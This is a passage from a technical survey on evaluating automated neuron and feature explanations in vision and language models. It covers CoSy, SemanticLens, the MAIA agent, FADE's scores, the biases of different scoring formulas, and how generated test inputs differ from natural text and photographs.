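Testing the same explanations on real photographs can help show whether the generator is at fault. *LINE* reports both kinds of test for Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), another method that writes free text, such as "various perched creatures". On the four models unaffected by a bug in DnD's code, its CoSy AUC averaged 0.83, below INVERT (0.84) and CLIP-Dissect (0.89). When SigLIP predicted the activations on real photographs, DnD had the highest average correlation, at 0.058, compared with 0.033 for INVERT and 0.032 for CLIP-Dissect. These correlations are all very low, so none of the methods predicts activations well over a whole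 dataset. The reversal still suggests that free text gets lower CoSy scores partly because it is hard to draw, or because specific labels score higher on CoSy than broad ones.

### Comparing a label with its rivals

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, adapted CoSy so that it compares a label with other labels instead of photographs. SemanticLens chooses each neuron's label from a fixed list. To grade the choice, an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, draws 40 images of every label on the list. Let $a$ be the neuron's average activation on the images of its chosen label, and let $a_{\text{low}}$ and $a_{\text{high}}$ be the lowest and highest averages for any label on the list. The score is

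$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{a - a_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}}$$

The score is 1 if no other label's images activate the neuron more, and 0 if none activate it less. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 9 for "strawberry", 7 for "cherry", 1 for "coffee mug", and between 1 and 9 for every other label. Then "cherry" scores $(7-1)/(9-1) = 0.75$.

CoSy would probably give "cherry" an AUC close to 1, because images of cherries activate this neuron far more than most photographs do. The normalized score is stricter because "strawberry" is on the list. A fixed list also saves work, since the same 40,000 images of the 1,000 ImageNet classes can test any number of neurons. But a label that is hard to draw still scores lower than one that is easy to draw.

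The scores depend heavily on the list. For 200 neurons in the last layer of a ResNet50, Dreyer and colleagues found these averages:

| Method | ImageNet class names | Broden labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.055 | 0.086 |
| INVERT | 0.797 | 0.343 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.713 | 0.490 |
| SemanticLens | 0.754 | 0.448 |

The Broden labels include colours, textures and parts of objects. INVERT drops from first to last of the three methods when the list changes.

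In the earliest of the four blocks of layers, random Broden labels scored 0.505. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to the small gap between a neuron's highest and lowest average activations there. A small gap isn't enough to explain the score, because the formula divides by the gap. For example, a random label has an expected score of 0.325 whether the average activations are 0, 1, 2 and 10 or 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The score depends on how the activations are spread between the extremes. In the last layer, a few labels activate a neuron strongly and most barely activate it, so a random label usually scores low. In the first block, the labels' average activations must be spread more evenly.

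INVERT's scores are hard to interpret without the random baseline. Its score of 0.595 in the first block is only a little better than chance, while its lower score of 0.343 in the last block is well above the random score of 0.086.

Bouanani and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, put neurons on a common scale in another way. They divide a neuron's average activation on generated images by its highest activation on any photograph in the dataset. One unusual photograph can make this score low, even for a good label. They also report the AUC and a simulation score on real photographs. If an explanation does well on real photographs but badly on generated images, the generator may be the problem.

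### An agent that draws and edits images

Generated images can also help find an explanation. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that uses them this way. In MAIA, GPT-4V, a model that handles text and images, writes short programs that use a set of tools. One tool retrieves the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most. Others generate images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 or edit existing ones with InstructPix2Pix. MAIA can also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V that has not been given the earlier experiments describe the images, which reduces the risk that the description includes only what fits the current hypothesis.

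MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes one such experiment. The photographs that most activated a neuron suggested it might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties. MAIA added a bow tie to an image of a face, and the activation rose. If the edit changed nothing else, the bow tie must have caused the increase, so facial expressions and chins can't fully explain the neuron's activations.

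To grade the explanations, Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN and with human experts who used the same tools. For each neuron, the test works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads each of the three descriptions and writes seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven neutral ones. For "intricate masks", it might write "a Venetian mask" and "a red bus". The three descriptions together give 42 prompts.
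2. Another copy of GPT-4 matches each description with the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it least, choosing from all 42.
3. The researchers generate the images and measure the neuron's activations. A good description should have high activations on its best-fitting images and low ones on the others.

MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's in all three vision models tested, and often did about as well as the experts'. The researchers note that the test mainly ranks the methods against each other. If all three descriptions miss what the neuron detects, the 42 images may not include it. The neutral prompts are also easy negatives.

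This test is fairer to abstract explanations than CoSy, because GPT-4 first turns the description into specific scenes. For example, it could turn "white areas" into prompts for a snowfield or a blank page. MILAN still did worse, which suggests that difficult prompts aren't the only reason for its low scores.

A comparison that did not use generated images for grading gave similar results. The researchers built 85 artificial neurons from a model that finds objects in images. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges read the correct label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the label better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73 percent of the time and the experts' to MILAN's 83 percent of the time. They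 preferred MAIA's to the experts' 53 percent of the time, which is nearly even.

The correct labels came from the same collection of human descriptions that researchers used to train MILAN, which should have helped MILAN if anything. MILAN's explanations therefore seem to be worse than the alternatives, as CoSy indicated, but they are probably better than CoSy's near-random scores imply.

### Newer generators

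MAIA's explanations improved when DALL-E 3 replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the older generator had limited the agent. Later improvements in image generators may matter less. *LINE* compared the best labels it found for 100 neurons using each of three generators. SDXL's images activated the neurons significantly more than Stable Diffusion 1.5's, but the newer FLUX.1 had no significant advantage over SDXL.

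Using the same generator for the search and the test mattered more. CoSy uses SDXL, and when *LINE* searched with FLUX.1 instead, its average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still well above the other methods. The two versions did equally well on real photographs. The drop shows that a label can score slightly higher if it suits the generator used to test it.

Image editing has improved too, but the edited images still need checking. MAIA's editing model sometimes failed to follow instructions, so the researchers told the agent to ask for replacements ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt") instead of removals. *LINE* uses a newer model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to remove the labelled object from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the corresponding neuron's activation close to zero. In other photographs, the model left the object in place or changed something else. It also sometimes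 changed the image's resolution, which can lower activations even if the label is wrong.

Two later projects build on MAIA. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that can run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reuse results from earlier experiments in its code. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a MAIA-style agent 25 rounds to label a visual concept, and the instructions recommend no more than three prompts or edits at a time.

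*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) also uses generated images to test explanations of neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, with a computer model of the neurons in place of the animals. Each explanation describes what excites a neuron and what suppresses it, and the researchers check whether images generated from it produce the predicted responses in the model. As with the voxel models, a good result may not hold for the living neurons.

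## What each scoring formula rewards

Simulation uses a correlation, detection uses balanced accuracy, and CoSy uses an AUC or a difference between averages. Some of these scores barely change when an explanation is too broad, and others when it is too narrow.

### Two lists of numbers

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all of these tests compare two lists of numbers. The activation vector $a$ gives the unit's activation on each test input. The concept vector $c$ gives the extent to which each input contains the explanation's concept. A formula $s$ turns the two vectors into a score, $s(a, c)$. For the six images in the pets example (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo), $a$ is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the explanation "dog" gives $c$ = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

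The concept vector $c$ holds the simulator's predictions in simulation and the raters' judgements in a study with human raters. In a test on generated inputs, $c$ is 1 for every input made from the explanation and 0 for all others.

Tests also differ in their inputs, their formula, and whether the vectors have one entry per token, per pixel or per whole input. Treating these choices separately let the researchers compare 18 formulas while keeping everything else the same. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) builds on this framework with statistical theory, including a bound on how far a score computed on a limited set of inputs can be from the score on inputs in general.

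### Deleting and adding labels

If someone makes a correct explanation worse, its score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues start from the correct concept vector and damage it in two ways:

- **Missing labels.** They change each 1 to a 0 with a probability of one half. This imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
- **Extra labels.** They change randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are twice as many 1s. This imitates an explanation that is too broad, such as "animals" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

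They rescale every formula to run from 0 to 1 and calculate the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001. A formula passes if this share is above 90 percent in both checks. This must hold for real units, averaged over eight groups from image and language models, and for ideal units, whose activations match a concept exactly. The table gives the share of real units whose score fell.

| Formula | Example of its use | Labels deleted | Labels added | Passes |
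|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Simulation on all inputs | 99% | 100% | yes |
| F1 | Huang and colleagues' audit | 94% | 100% | yes |
| IoU | Network Dissection | 94% | 100% | yes |
| Recall | People rating the strongest inputs | 99% | 0% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | Detection and fuzzing | 99% | 54% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random | OpenAI's simulation | 88% | 60% | no |
| Precision | Generated sentences | 46% | 100% | no |
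| AUC | CoSy | 53% | 100% | no |
| Mean activation difference | CoSy, SASC | 60% | 99% | no |

The averages hide some variation. In one scene classifier, deleting labels lowered F1 for only 57 percent of the output neurons.

"AUC" refers to two different measurements. CoSy's AUC is the chance that an input made from the explanation activates the unit more than a control input does. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the reverse, the chance that a model given the description assigns higher odds of activation to an activating passage than to an inactive one. The reverse AUC has the opposite weakness to CoSy's. It fell for 95 percent of units when Oikarinen and colleagues deleted labels, but for only 59 percent when they added them. Researchers can partly compensate by using inactive passages that are harder to tell from activating ones. The 2026 study uses 50 random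 inactive passages per feature, plus up to 50 on which a similar feature is active.

Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. When an ideal unit activates on more than a tenth of the inputs, the score from every formula except recall falls clearly after the researchers add false labels. When it activates on one input in a thousand, the false labels cover only a thousandth of the inactive inputs, so balanced accuracy falls by just 0.0005 and top-and-random correlation by 0.0002. Deleting labels lowers CoSy's AUC by only 0.0003. Ordinary correlation, before rescaling, still drops from 1 to about 0.71 in both checks. SAE features are often even rarer, so a formula that works only for common concepts is a poor choice for them.

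Errors in real explanations aren't random, so the team repeated the checks with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. For example, an explanation that is too broad might name the category above the correct one. The same formulas passed and failed as before, but some failures were milder. Balanced accuracy fell for 65 percent of units with real broader categories, compared with none for random labels. A real broader category in ImageNet is often much more than twice the size of the original class, which makes the error easier to detect.

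### Units with known functions

A good formula must pass both checks, but passing them doesn't prove that a formula is good. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also tested the formulas on units with known functions, such as the output neurons of classifiers. They scored every pairing of a unit with an explanation and measured how well each formula ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. A result of 1 means that every correct pair ranked above every incorrect one, and random scores give a result near 0.

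The table gives the average over ten settings and the results for two of them. Both use the same ImageNet classifier, but the second adds 400 broader categories as units and as possible explanations.

| Formula | Average of ten settings | ImageNet classes only | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| F1 or IoU | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
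| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| AUC (as in CoSy) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

When every wrong explanation names a different class, almost any formula can find the right one. Formulas differ in how well they do this only when some of the wrong explanations are broader or narrower versions of the right one. Kopf and colleagues' check of CoSy used random class names, so it was also an easy test.

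Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the activations, averaged 0.09, or 0.34 with top-and-random sampling. It does badly because most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the unit, and the order of these irrelevant inputs largely determines the score. Cosine similarity, which is related to correlation, passed both checks and averaged 0.87. But when the researchers added 1 to every activation of one group of units, its result dropped from 0.90 to 0.04. They recommend correlation instead, because the next layer can cancel out a hidden neuron's average activation, which therefore has no functional importance.

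Output neurons may differ from the hidden units people most want to explain, and Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on this ranking. The two checks are better evidence, because the problem with rare concepts follows from the formulas themselves.

### The same error in two directions

Suppose a researcher has 100,000 texts, and the concept named in an explanation appears in 100 of them. The unit activates on all 100, but also on 1 percent of the remaining texts, which is another 999. Only 100 of the 1,099 activating texts, or 9 percent, contain the concept, so the explanation leaves out most of what activates the unit. CoSy's kind of AUC is still about 0.99, because texts with the concept always activate the unit and 99 percent of other texts don't.

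In the reverse case, the unit activates on only 100 texts, but the explanation fits those and 999 others, so it is much too broad. The table compares the two cases, treating each activation as on or off and counting ties in the AUC as half.

| Score | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Recall | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| AUC (as in CoSy) | 0.995 | 0.55 |
| Balanced accuracy (as in detection) | 0.55 | 0.995 |
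| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Correlation, all texts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Top-and-random simulation favours explanations that are too broad, while CoSy-style tests on generated inputs favour ones that are too narrow. In the too-broad case, the explanation fits all the activating texts, which make up half of the top-and-random sample, and the random half contains few false positives. In the full collection, however, false positives outnumber correct predictions by ten to one.

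EleutherAI noted in 2024 that simulation is biased toward recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this bias explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations with high simulation scores.

Top-and-random sampling can also hide that an explanation is too narrow. The correlation of 0.22 in the table assumes that the unit activates equally strongly on all 1,099 texts. If the 100 texts with the concept are also the ones with the strongest activations, the top half of the sample contains only those texts, and the correlation rises to 0.99. The check with missing labels doesn't cover this case because it deletes labels at random, while real explanations tend to miss the weaker activations. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its author judged that 92 percent of the labels described their feature's strongest examples at least partly,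 but even a label that described those examples accurately didn't reliably describe how the feature behaved on other inputs.

Formulas that ignore how rare a concept is remain common. Neuronpedia calculates its fuzzing score as balanced accuracy. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four active and four inactive passages per feature and takes the harmonic mean of the share of each group that a judging model classifies correctly. The harmonic mean is low if either share is low, but it doesn't correct for having so few inactive passages. In the too-broad example, there is a 96 percent chance that none of the four inactive passages would fit the explanation, and the explanation would then get a perfect score.

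### What generated inputs leave out

Every positive example in a generated test comes from the explanation, so inputs that activate the neuron but are missing from the explanation can appear only among the negatives. Negative sentences about unrelated subjects almost never include such inputs, as the "belt" example showed. Random photographs may include a few, but the omission still has little effect on the score.

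Suppose a neuron responds to pets and its label is "dog". CoSy's generated images all show dogs, and they all activate the neuron. The control photographs include some cats and dogs, which also activate it. The test treats both as negatives, but only the cats are evidence that the label is too narrow, because the dogs fit it.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the concept vector in such a test is already missing labels, because it has a 0 for every dog in the control set. A formula that is insensitive to missing labels, such as AUC or the mean activation difference, is therefore a sensible choice, since these dogs don't lower its score much. But the cats don't lower it much either, and generating more images doesn't help, because they would all show dogs.

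In an appendix, they suggest three remedies:

1. **Measure recall separately.** Researchers can measure precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, and then combine them into F1, as Huang and colleagues did. People could also judge recall by rating the strongest inputs.
2. **Label every input.** A second model can judge whether each input contains the concept, including the control inputs. The dogs in the control set then count as positives and the cats as negatives, so the researchers can use a correlation.
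3. **Combine formulas with opposite weaknesses.** For example, the harmonic mean of the two kinds of AUC passes both checks.

The third remedy is the least certain. A combination of two formulas with the same weakness still fails, and even formulas with different weaknesses can combine badly. In the ranking test on ImageNet with broader categories, the harmonic mean of recall and the kind of AUC CoSy uses scored 0.89 with the correct labels but only 0.008 with labels from SigLIP. Ordinary correlation scored 0.94 and 0.70 in the same two tests.

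### Correcting for the choice of inputs

Researchers can keep most of the savings from top-and-random sampling and remove its bias by weighting the inputs. If uniform sampling would select an input with probability $p(x)$ and the actual method selects it with probability $q(x)$, the input receives the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

An input ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much. In the too-broad example, each activating text would have a weight of about 1/500, and with enough texts the correlation would be near 0.30 instead of 0.99. With few texts, the result would still be very uncertain, because it would depend on whether the random half included a false positive.

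Oikarinen and colleagues use this correction, known as importance sampling, in their study of human raters. They first use SigLIP to estimate which images contain the concept. They then use this estimate and the neuron's activation to predict which images will strongly affect the correlation, and sample those more often. They needed about a thirtieth as many labels as with uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy.

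Rater errors are also a serious problem when a concept is rare. Raters on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk mislabeled about 13 percent of images. If one image in a thousand shows a lizard, a rater with this error rate would label about 130 of the other 999 as lizards. The researchers therefore combine the ratings with the known error rate and SigLIP's estimate to calculate the probability that each image contains the concept.

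With two raters and 90 images, the cost fell from about $600 to 72 cents per explanation. The expected error in the correlation was 12 to 16 percent of its value, depending on whether the calculation included SigLIP's estimates. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) describes a later design that uses three raters and 180 images at about $2.20 per explanation, yet its expected error is higher, at about 20 to 25 percent. The original error estimate, from a small trial with five clear-cut neurons, was probably too optimistic.

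The team used the original design to compare five methods on 200 neurons from two image models. Linear Explanations, limited here to one concept per neuron, had the highest average correlation at 0.19. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.16, and INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA all averaged about 0.12. Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, which may have helped it, but it also came first when the researchers left out SigLIP's estimates. They think it did well because it fits the whole range of activations, while the methods based on language models focus on the inputs that activate a neuron most and produce explanations that are too specific. CoSy's scores tend to miss this kind of error.

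### FADE's separate scores

A single score can't show why an explanation failed, so *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses generated and existing text to calculate four scores for language models. Clarity, responsiveness and purity concern a unit's activations, and faithfulness concerns the unit's effect on the model's output.

**Clarity** tests whether a language model can write activating text from the description. The researchers compare the unit's activations on this text with its activations on sentences from an existing collection:

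$$\text{clarity} = |2 \times \text{AUC} - 1|$$

The score is 0 if the activations don't separate the two sets and 1 if they separate them completely. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a description can also score well if the text written from it makes the activations unusually low. This allows for neurons that represent a concept with negative values.

**Responsiveness** uses the same formula on existing sentences. A language model rates each sentence 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. The researchers discard the sentences rated 1 and compare the unit's activations on the other two groups.

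**Purity** measures how far the concept accounts for the strongest activations. Sort the rated sentences by activation, from strongest to weakest. For each cut-off $j$, let $p_j$ be the share of sentences above it that contain the concept, and let $r_j$ be the share of all sentences with the concept that are above it. Purity is the average precision:

$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

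Suppose there are 100 rated sentences, and only the five with the sixth to tenth strongest activations contain the concept. Each of these five activates the unit more than 90 of the 95 others do, so the AUC is 0.95 and responsiveness is 0.89. But $p_j$ at the five sentences is 1/6, 2/7, 3/8, 4/9 and 5/10, and purity is the average of these values, 0.35. Purity is low because something other than the concept causes the strongest activations. Responsiveness is still high because the five sentences rank above the 90 weakest.

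Puri and colleagues give four examples of how the scores can help identify what is wrong:

| Feature | Problem | What the scores show |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | It responds to "under someone's belt", but the description is "belt" | Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity |
| 1776 | It responds strongly to "each", but also to many unrelated words | Reduced clarity and purity |
| 7657 | The description gives the main concept, but the feature responds to others too | Low purity |
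| 10647 | The description is too broad | Low responsiveness and purity |

Feature 128 is a real counterpart of the imaginary "belt" unit. Its clarity is low because a generator can easily write about ordinary belts. Such sentences are rare in existing text, and Puri and colleagues' sampling makes them rarer still among the rated sentences. They take 50 of the 500 sentences from those with the strongest activations and divide the rest equally among four bands of activation, one of which is the top 5 percent, so about a third of the rated sentences come from the top 5 percent. Feature 128's high responsiveness and purity may reflect this sampling as much as the quality of the description.

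Purity also depends on the choice of sentences, because it is measured by average precision, which varies with how common the concept is in the sample. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, warns for the same reason against comparing average precision between datasets where the condition is not equally common. A purity of 0.7 in FADE therefore doesn't mean that 70 percent of the text that activates the unit contains the concept.

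Low clarity was a particular problem for SAE features. In Gemma-2-2b, Puri and colleagues' own descriptions averaged 0.67 for clarity and 0.61 for purity on neurons, compared with 0.57 and 0.69 on SAE features. Many of the SAE descriptions named roughly the right concept but left out a necessary detail. For example, a description about the token "self" in object-oriented programming scored 0.93 for responsiveness and 0.81 for purity but low for clarity, because the feature activated on only some uses of "self". When the SAE had 65,000 features instead of 16,000, average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46, while purity fell only from 0.69 to 0.66. This may be because a larger SAE divides concepts more finely, so its descriptions have to be more exact.

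### High simulation scores with low purity

Puri and colleagues also compared FADE's scores with simulation scores for 1,000 neurons from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using descriptions that Choi and colleagues had selected by simulation score. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity.

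For example, the description of neuron 5183, which had a simulation score of 0.77, is about names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". Text written from this description activates the neuron, and the description has good clarity and responsiveness. But its purity is close to zero, because the neuron also activates strongly on the word "is" in certain contexts and on some patterns in computer code. Puri and colleagues' own description, which mentions only the word "is", has lower clarity and responsiveness but much higher purity. Neither description covers everything that activates the neuron.

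Across the sample, the researchers' descriptions had slightly lower clarity than Choi and colleagues' but much higher responsiveness and purity. They suggest the earlier descriptions did worse because the explainer's training favoured high simulation scores. But they had used FADE's results to improve their own prompts, so the comparison favours their method, just as selecting by simulation score favours Choi and colleagues'.

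The difference in purity may also come partly from the test data. Choi and colleagues used chat logs and web pages, while FADE used the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, court documents and computer code. The BERT study found that a neuron's strongest inputs can differ greatly between collections, so a description of names could fit the strongest activations in chat logs and still have low purity on the Pile. Researchers would need to calculate both scores on the same text to separate the effect of the formula from that of the data.

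## How generated inputs differ from natural ones

Test results depend on the text or images used, and generated inputs differ from natural ones in many ways besides the concept they illustrate. CoSy and FADE's clarity score both compare generated positives with natural negatives. If a unit responds to one of these other differences, its response raises the explanation's score.

Suppose a unit has the explanation "gardening". The table gives its average activation on three kinds of text, in standard deviations above its average on natural text.

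| | Natural text | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to gardening | 0 | 1.2 |
| About gardening | not measured | 1.6 |

A test that compares generated gardening sentences with natural controls reports an effect of 1.6. The generated sentences about other subjects show where it comes from:

$$\underbrace{1.6 - 0}_{\text{reported}} = \underbrace{(1.6 - 1.2)}_{\text{gardening: } 0.4} + \underbrace{(1.2 - 0)}_{\text{machine-made: } 1.2}$$

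Gardening accounts for only 0.4, a quarter of the reported effect. Any explanation of this unit, even a wrong one, would get the remaining 1.2. If the activations in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, "gardening" gets an AUC of 0.87 and an irrelevant explanation gets 0.80. When both groups are generated text, "gardening" gets only 0.61.

The error matters less when a researcher compares several explanations of the same unit. If generated text adds 1.2 to every score, the order of the explanations stays the same. The order can change, however, if one method's explanations lead to longer or more formal sentences than another's. Comparisons between units are less reliable, because one unit may respond strongly to generated text and another not at all.

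Generated text can also lower a unit's activation. If generated text averaged −1.2 without gardening and −0.8 with it, gardening would still add 0.4, but the reported effect would be −0.8. Because FADE's clarity score ignores the direction of a difference, this drop can raise the score of a wrong explanation.

### Where the differences come from

Generators tend to produce typical examples. Kopf and colleagues describe CoSy's images as "prototypical", and the sentences in Huang and colleagues' audit are similar. One sentence used to test an explanation about the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists introduces Stephen Hawking as a renowned physicist. If the unit responds only to very famous scientists, the explanation is too broad but could still score well on such sentences.

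The problem is probably worst for broad explanations. "Animal" covers many more kinds of picture than "pug", so its images should vary more. Kopf and colleagues generated 50 images of a pug, 50 of a ladybug, and 50 of each broader category above them, up to "entity". They found no correlation between the breadth of a category and the variety of its images. The test was small, with only two starting points, but it suggests that 50 images of "animal" may cover only a small part of the word's meaning.

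Generated sentences also name their subject more directly than most writing does. A novel, for example, can describe a divorce for pages without using the word. Generated inputs therefore favour units that respond to a word over units that respond to the concept, as in the "crisis" example.

An input's length can also affect its score, depending on how the researcher combines the activations of individual tokens. Suppose a unit's activation is 8 on each mention of its concept and 0 elsewhere. With one mention each, a generated sentence of 10 tokens averages 0.8 and a natural passage of 40 tokens averages 0.2, a fourfold difference due only to length.

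Taking the highest activation in each text removes this difference but can favour longer texts. If a unit has a 1 percent chance of activating by accident on each token, it will do so at least once in about 10 percent of 10-token sentences and 63 percent of 100-token passages. This puts short generated positives at a disadvantage against long natural controls.

Puri and colleagues criticise earlier generated test sets for containing only about 5 to 20 examples, often with a rigid sentence structure. They also warn that a language model may leave out the language when a concept appears in English, but specify it when the same concept appears in another language. If the generator writes in English by default, its inputs won't reveal that an explanation should have said "in English".

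A single sentence also lacks the context of a longer document. For example, a unit might activate on a surname only if the person's full name came earlier. The explanation "surnames of people already introduced" would be correct, but a generator that writes ten separate sentences might not mention anyone twice in the same sentence, in which case the unit would never activate. In image tests, prompts can be written to remove context. CoSy's usual prompt asks for a close-up, which leaves out much of an object's surroundings.

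The generator can also make mistakes. Suppose a unit responds to words containing "ab", and its explanation says so. If 5 of the 20 words generated to match the explanation lack those letters, precision can't exceed 0.75, even though the explanation is perfect. Because of such errors, Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with a program when testing explanations about spelling.

### When a model has to avoid a concept

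When a model generates the negative inputs as well as the positive ones, it may mention a subject it was told to avoid, or avoid it in an unnatural way. Asked to describe a kitchen without referring to heat, it might write "The kitchen had no heat of any kind". A unit that responds to heat may activate on that sentence, which would lower the score of a correct explanation. A model might also avoid sadness by making every negative input cheerful. A unit that is less active on cheerful text would then seem to respond to sadness.

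Puri and colleagues compare this to asking someone not to think about pink elephants. FADE therefore draws its negatives at random from an existing collection. Singh and colleagues, whose SASC method generates both positive and negative examples, also warn that badly written negatives could bias the score, and suggest using neutral text from a general collection instead.

Using natural text for the negatives solves this problem but brings back the 1.2 in the gardening example, because only the positives are then generated. Both choices require checking how the unit responds to generated text in general.

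### Generated images and photographs

In the first of two checks, Kopf and colleagues measured how closely generated images resembled photographs of the same thing. They used 50 ImageNet classes, five prompts and two generators (SDXL and Stable Cascade). CLIP turned each image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and they calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

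| Prompt | Similarity to photographs: SDXL | Stable Cascade | Similarity to each other: SDXL | Stable Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a [concept] | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| a painting of [concept] | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| photo of [concept] | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| realistic photo of [concept] | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| realistic photo of a close up of [concept] | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

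Except for the painting prompt, the choice of prompt made little difference to how closely the images resembled photographs. The close-up prompt with SDXL did best, so CoSy uses it for objects, though it also produced SDXL's least varied images. For scenes such as those in the Places365 dataset, "photo of" worked better.

The generated images resemble each other much more than they resemble photographs. Part of this gap is expected, since photographs of one class also differ from each other. Estimating the size of that part would require the similarity between pairs of photographs. CLIP may also miss details, such as texture or sharpness, that affect a neuron.

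The researchers therefore also compared activations directly. For each output neuron in the four classifiers from their check with known answers, they compared activations on generated images of the neuron's class with activations on photographs of that class. In all four classifiers, the median activation was slightly higher for the generated images, but the difference was within one standard deviation of zero. The generated images may show more typical, clearly visible objects, which could explain the difference just as well as traces of the generator could.

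That comparison holds the concept fixed. The gardening example also needs generated images of something unrelated, which CoSy's check with random class names provides. For ResNet18, the mean activation difference (MAD) was 6.46 with the true names and −0.11 with random ones, so the concept accounts for $6.46 - (-0.11) = 6.57$, almost the same as the reported effect. Random names also scored close to zero in the other classifiers, so being machine-made added almost nothing on average.

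Scores for individual neurons may still shift. The random scores had standard deviations of 0.73 to 1.10 across neurons, though part of that spread must come from which class each neuron was assigned. A shift of 0.8 would hardly matter for a score of 6.46, but it would matter a great deal for hidden neurons in ViT-B/16, where CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged only 1.29.

Output neurons are also a favourable case, because training pushes them to respond only to their class. For hidden neurons, MILAN's weak explanations provide a rough check. Their average MAD was −0.08 in the second-to-last layer of the ImageNet ResNet50 and 0.12 in ViT-B/16. If generated images strongly raised activations there, even poor explanations should have scored higher. Earlier layers respond more to texture and colour, so they could behave differently.

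### Traces of machine writing in language models

For language models, the equivalent test would compare a unit's activations on human-written and generated text about the same subject. The closest evidence comes from research on detecting AI-written text.

In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features of Gemma-2-2B that could separate human from machine text. They summed each feature's activations over a text and classified the text by whether the total passed a threshold. Some features worked well on their own across many subjects. One that seems to track repetition was nearly perfect on text from GPT-3.5 and later OpenAI models.

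Neuronpedia explains another of these general features as a response to keywords about diabetes. Kuznetsov and colleagues instead link its strong activations to assertive claims, which are common in machine-written text. If they are right, generated sentences about diabetes could activate the feature because they are assertive, which would make the diabetes explanation look correct. Generated sentences about an unrelated subject would reveal the mistake, because they should activate the feature too.

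Summing the activations makes these results harder to apply to test sentences, since a longer text can have a higher total without differing in style. Two features, one that detects text from GPT-3.5 and later models and one that detects text from the Bloom models, were also very sensitive to sentence length. The general features did worse than chance on text from older models such as Flan and T0.

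*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* uses each feature's highest activation in a text instead of the sum. The researchers took existing SAE features of the same model and trained only a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight. The classifier's AUC was between 0.94 and 0.96 on three collections outside its training data. Some of this success comes from subject matter, since many of the most useful features concerned things like HTML and software licences.

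Peer reviews of scientific papers give a closer match in subject. There the same kind of classifier separated human reviews from those by GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B almost perfectly. A version built on a model trained as a detector shows some of the differences in vocabulary:

| Feature's explanation | Human reviews with the feature active | Machine-written reviews with the feature active |
|---|---|---|
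| the word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| the word "potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| "seem" or "seems", expressing an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |

Suppose a unit responds to the word "thorough" and has the wrong explanation "reviews of scientific papers". Generated reviews will often contain "thorough", so many of them will activate the unit and the explanation will look right. Human reviews would activate it much less often. The bias is reversed for a unit that responds to "seems", which generated reviews would rarely activate.

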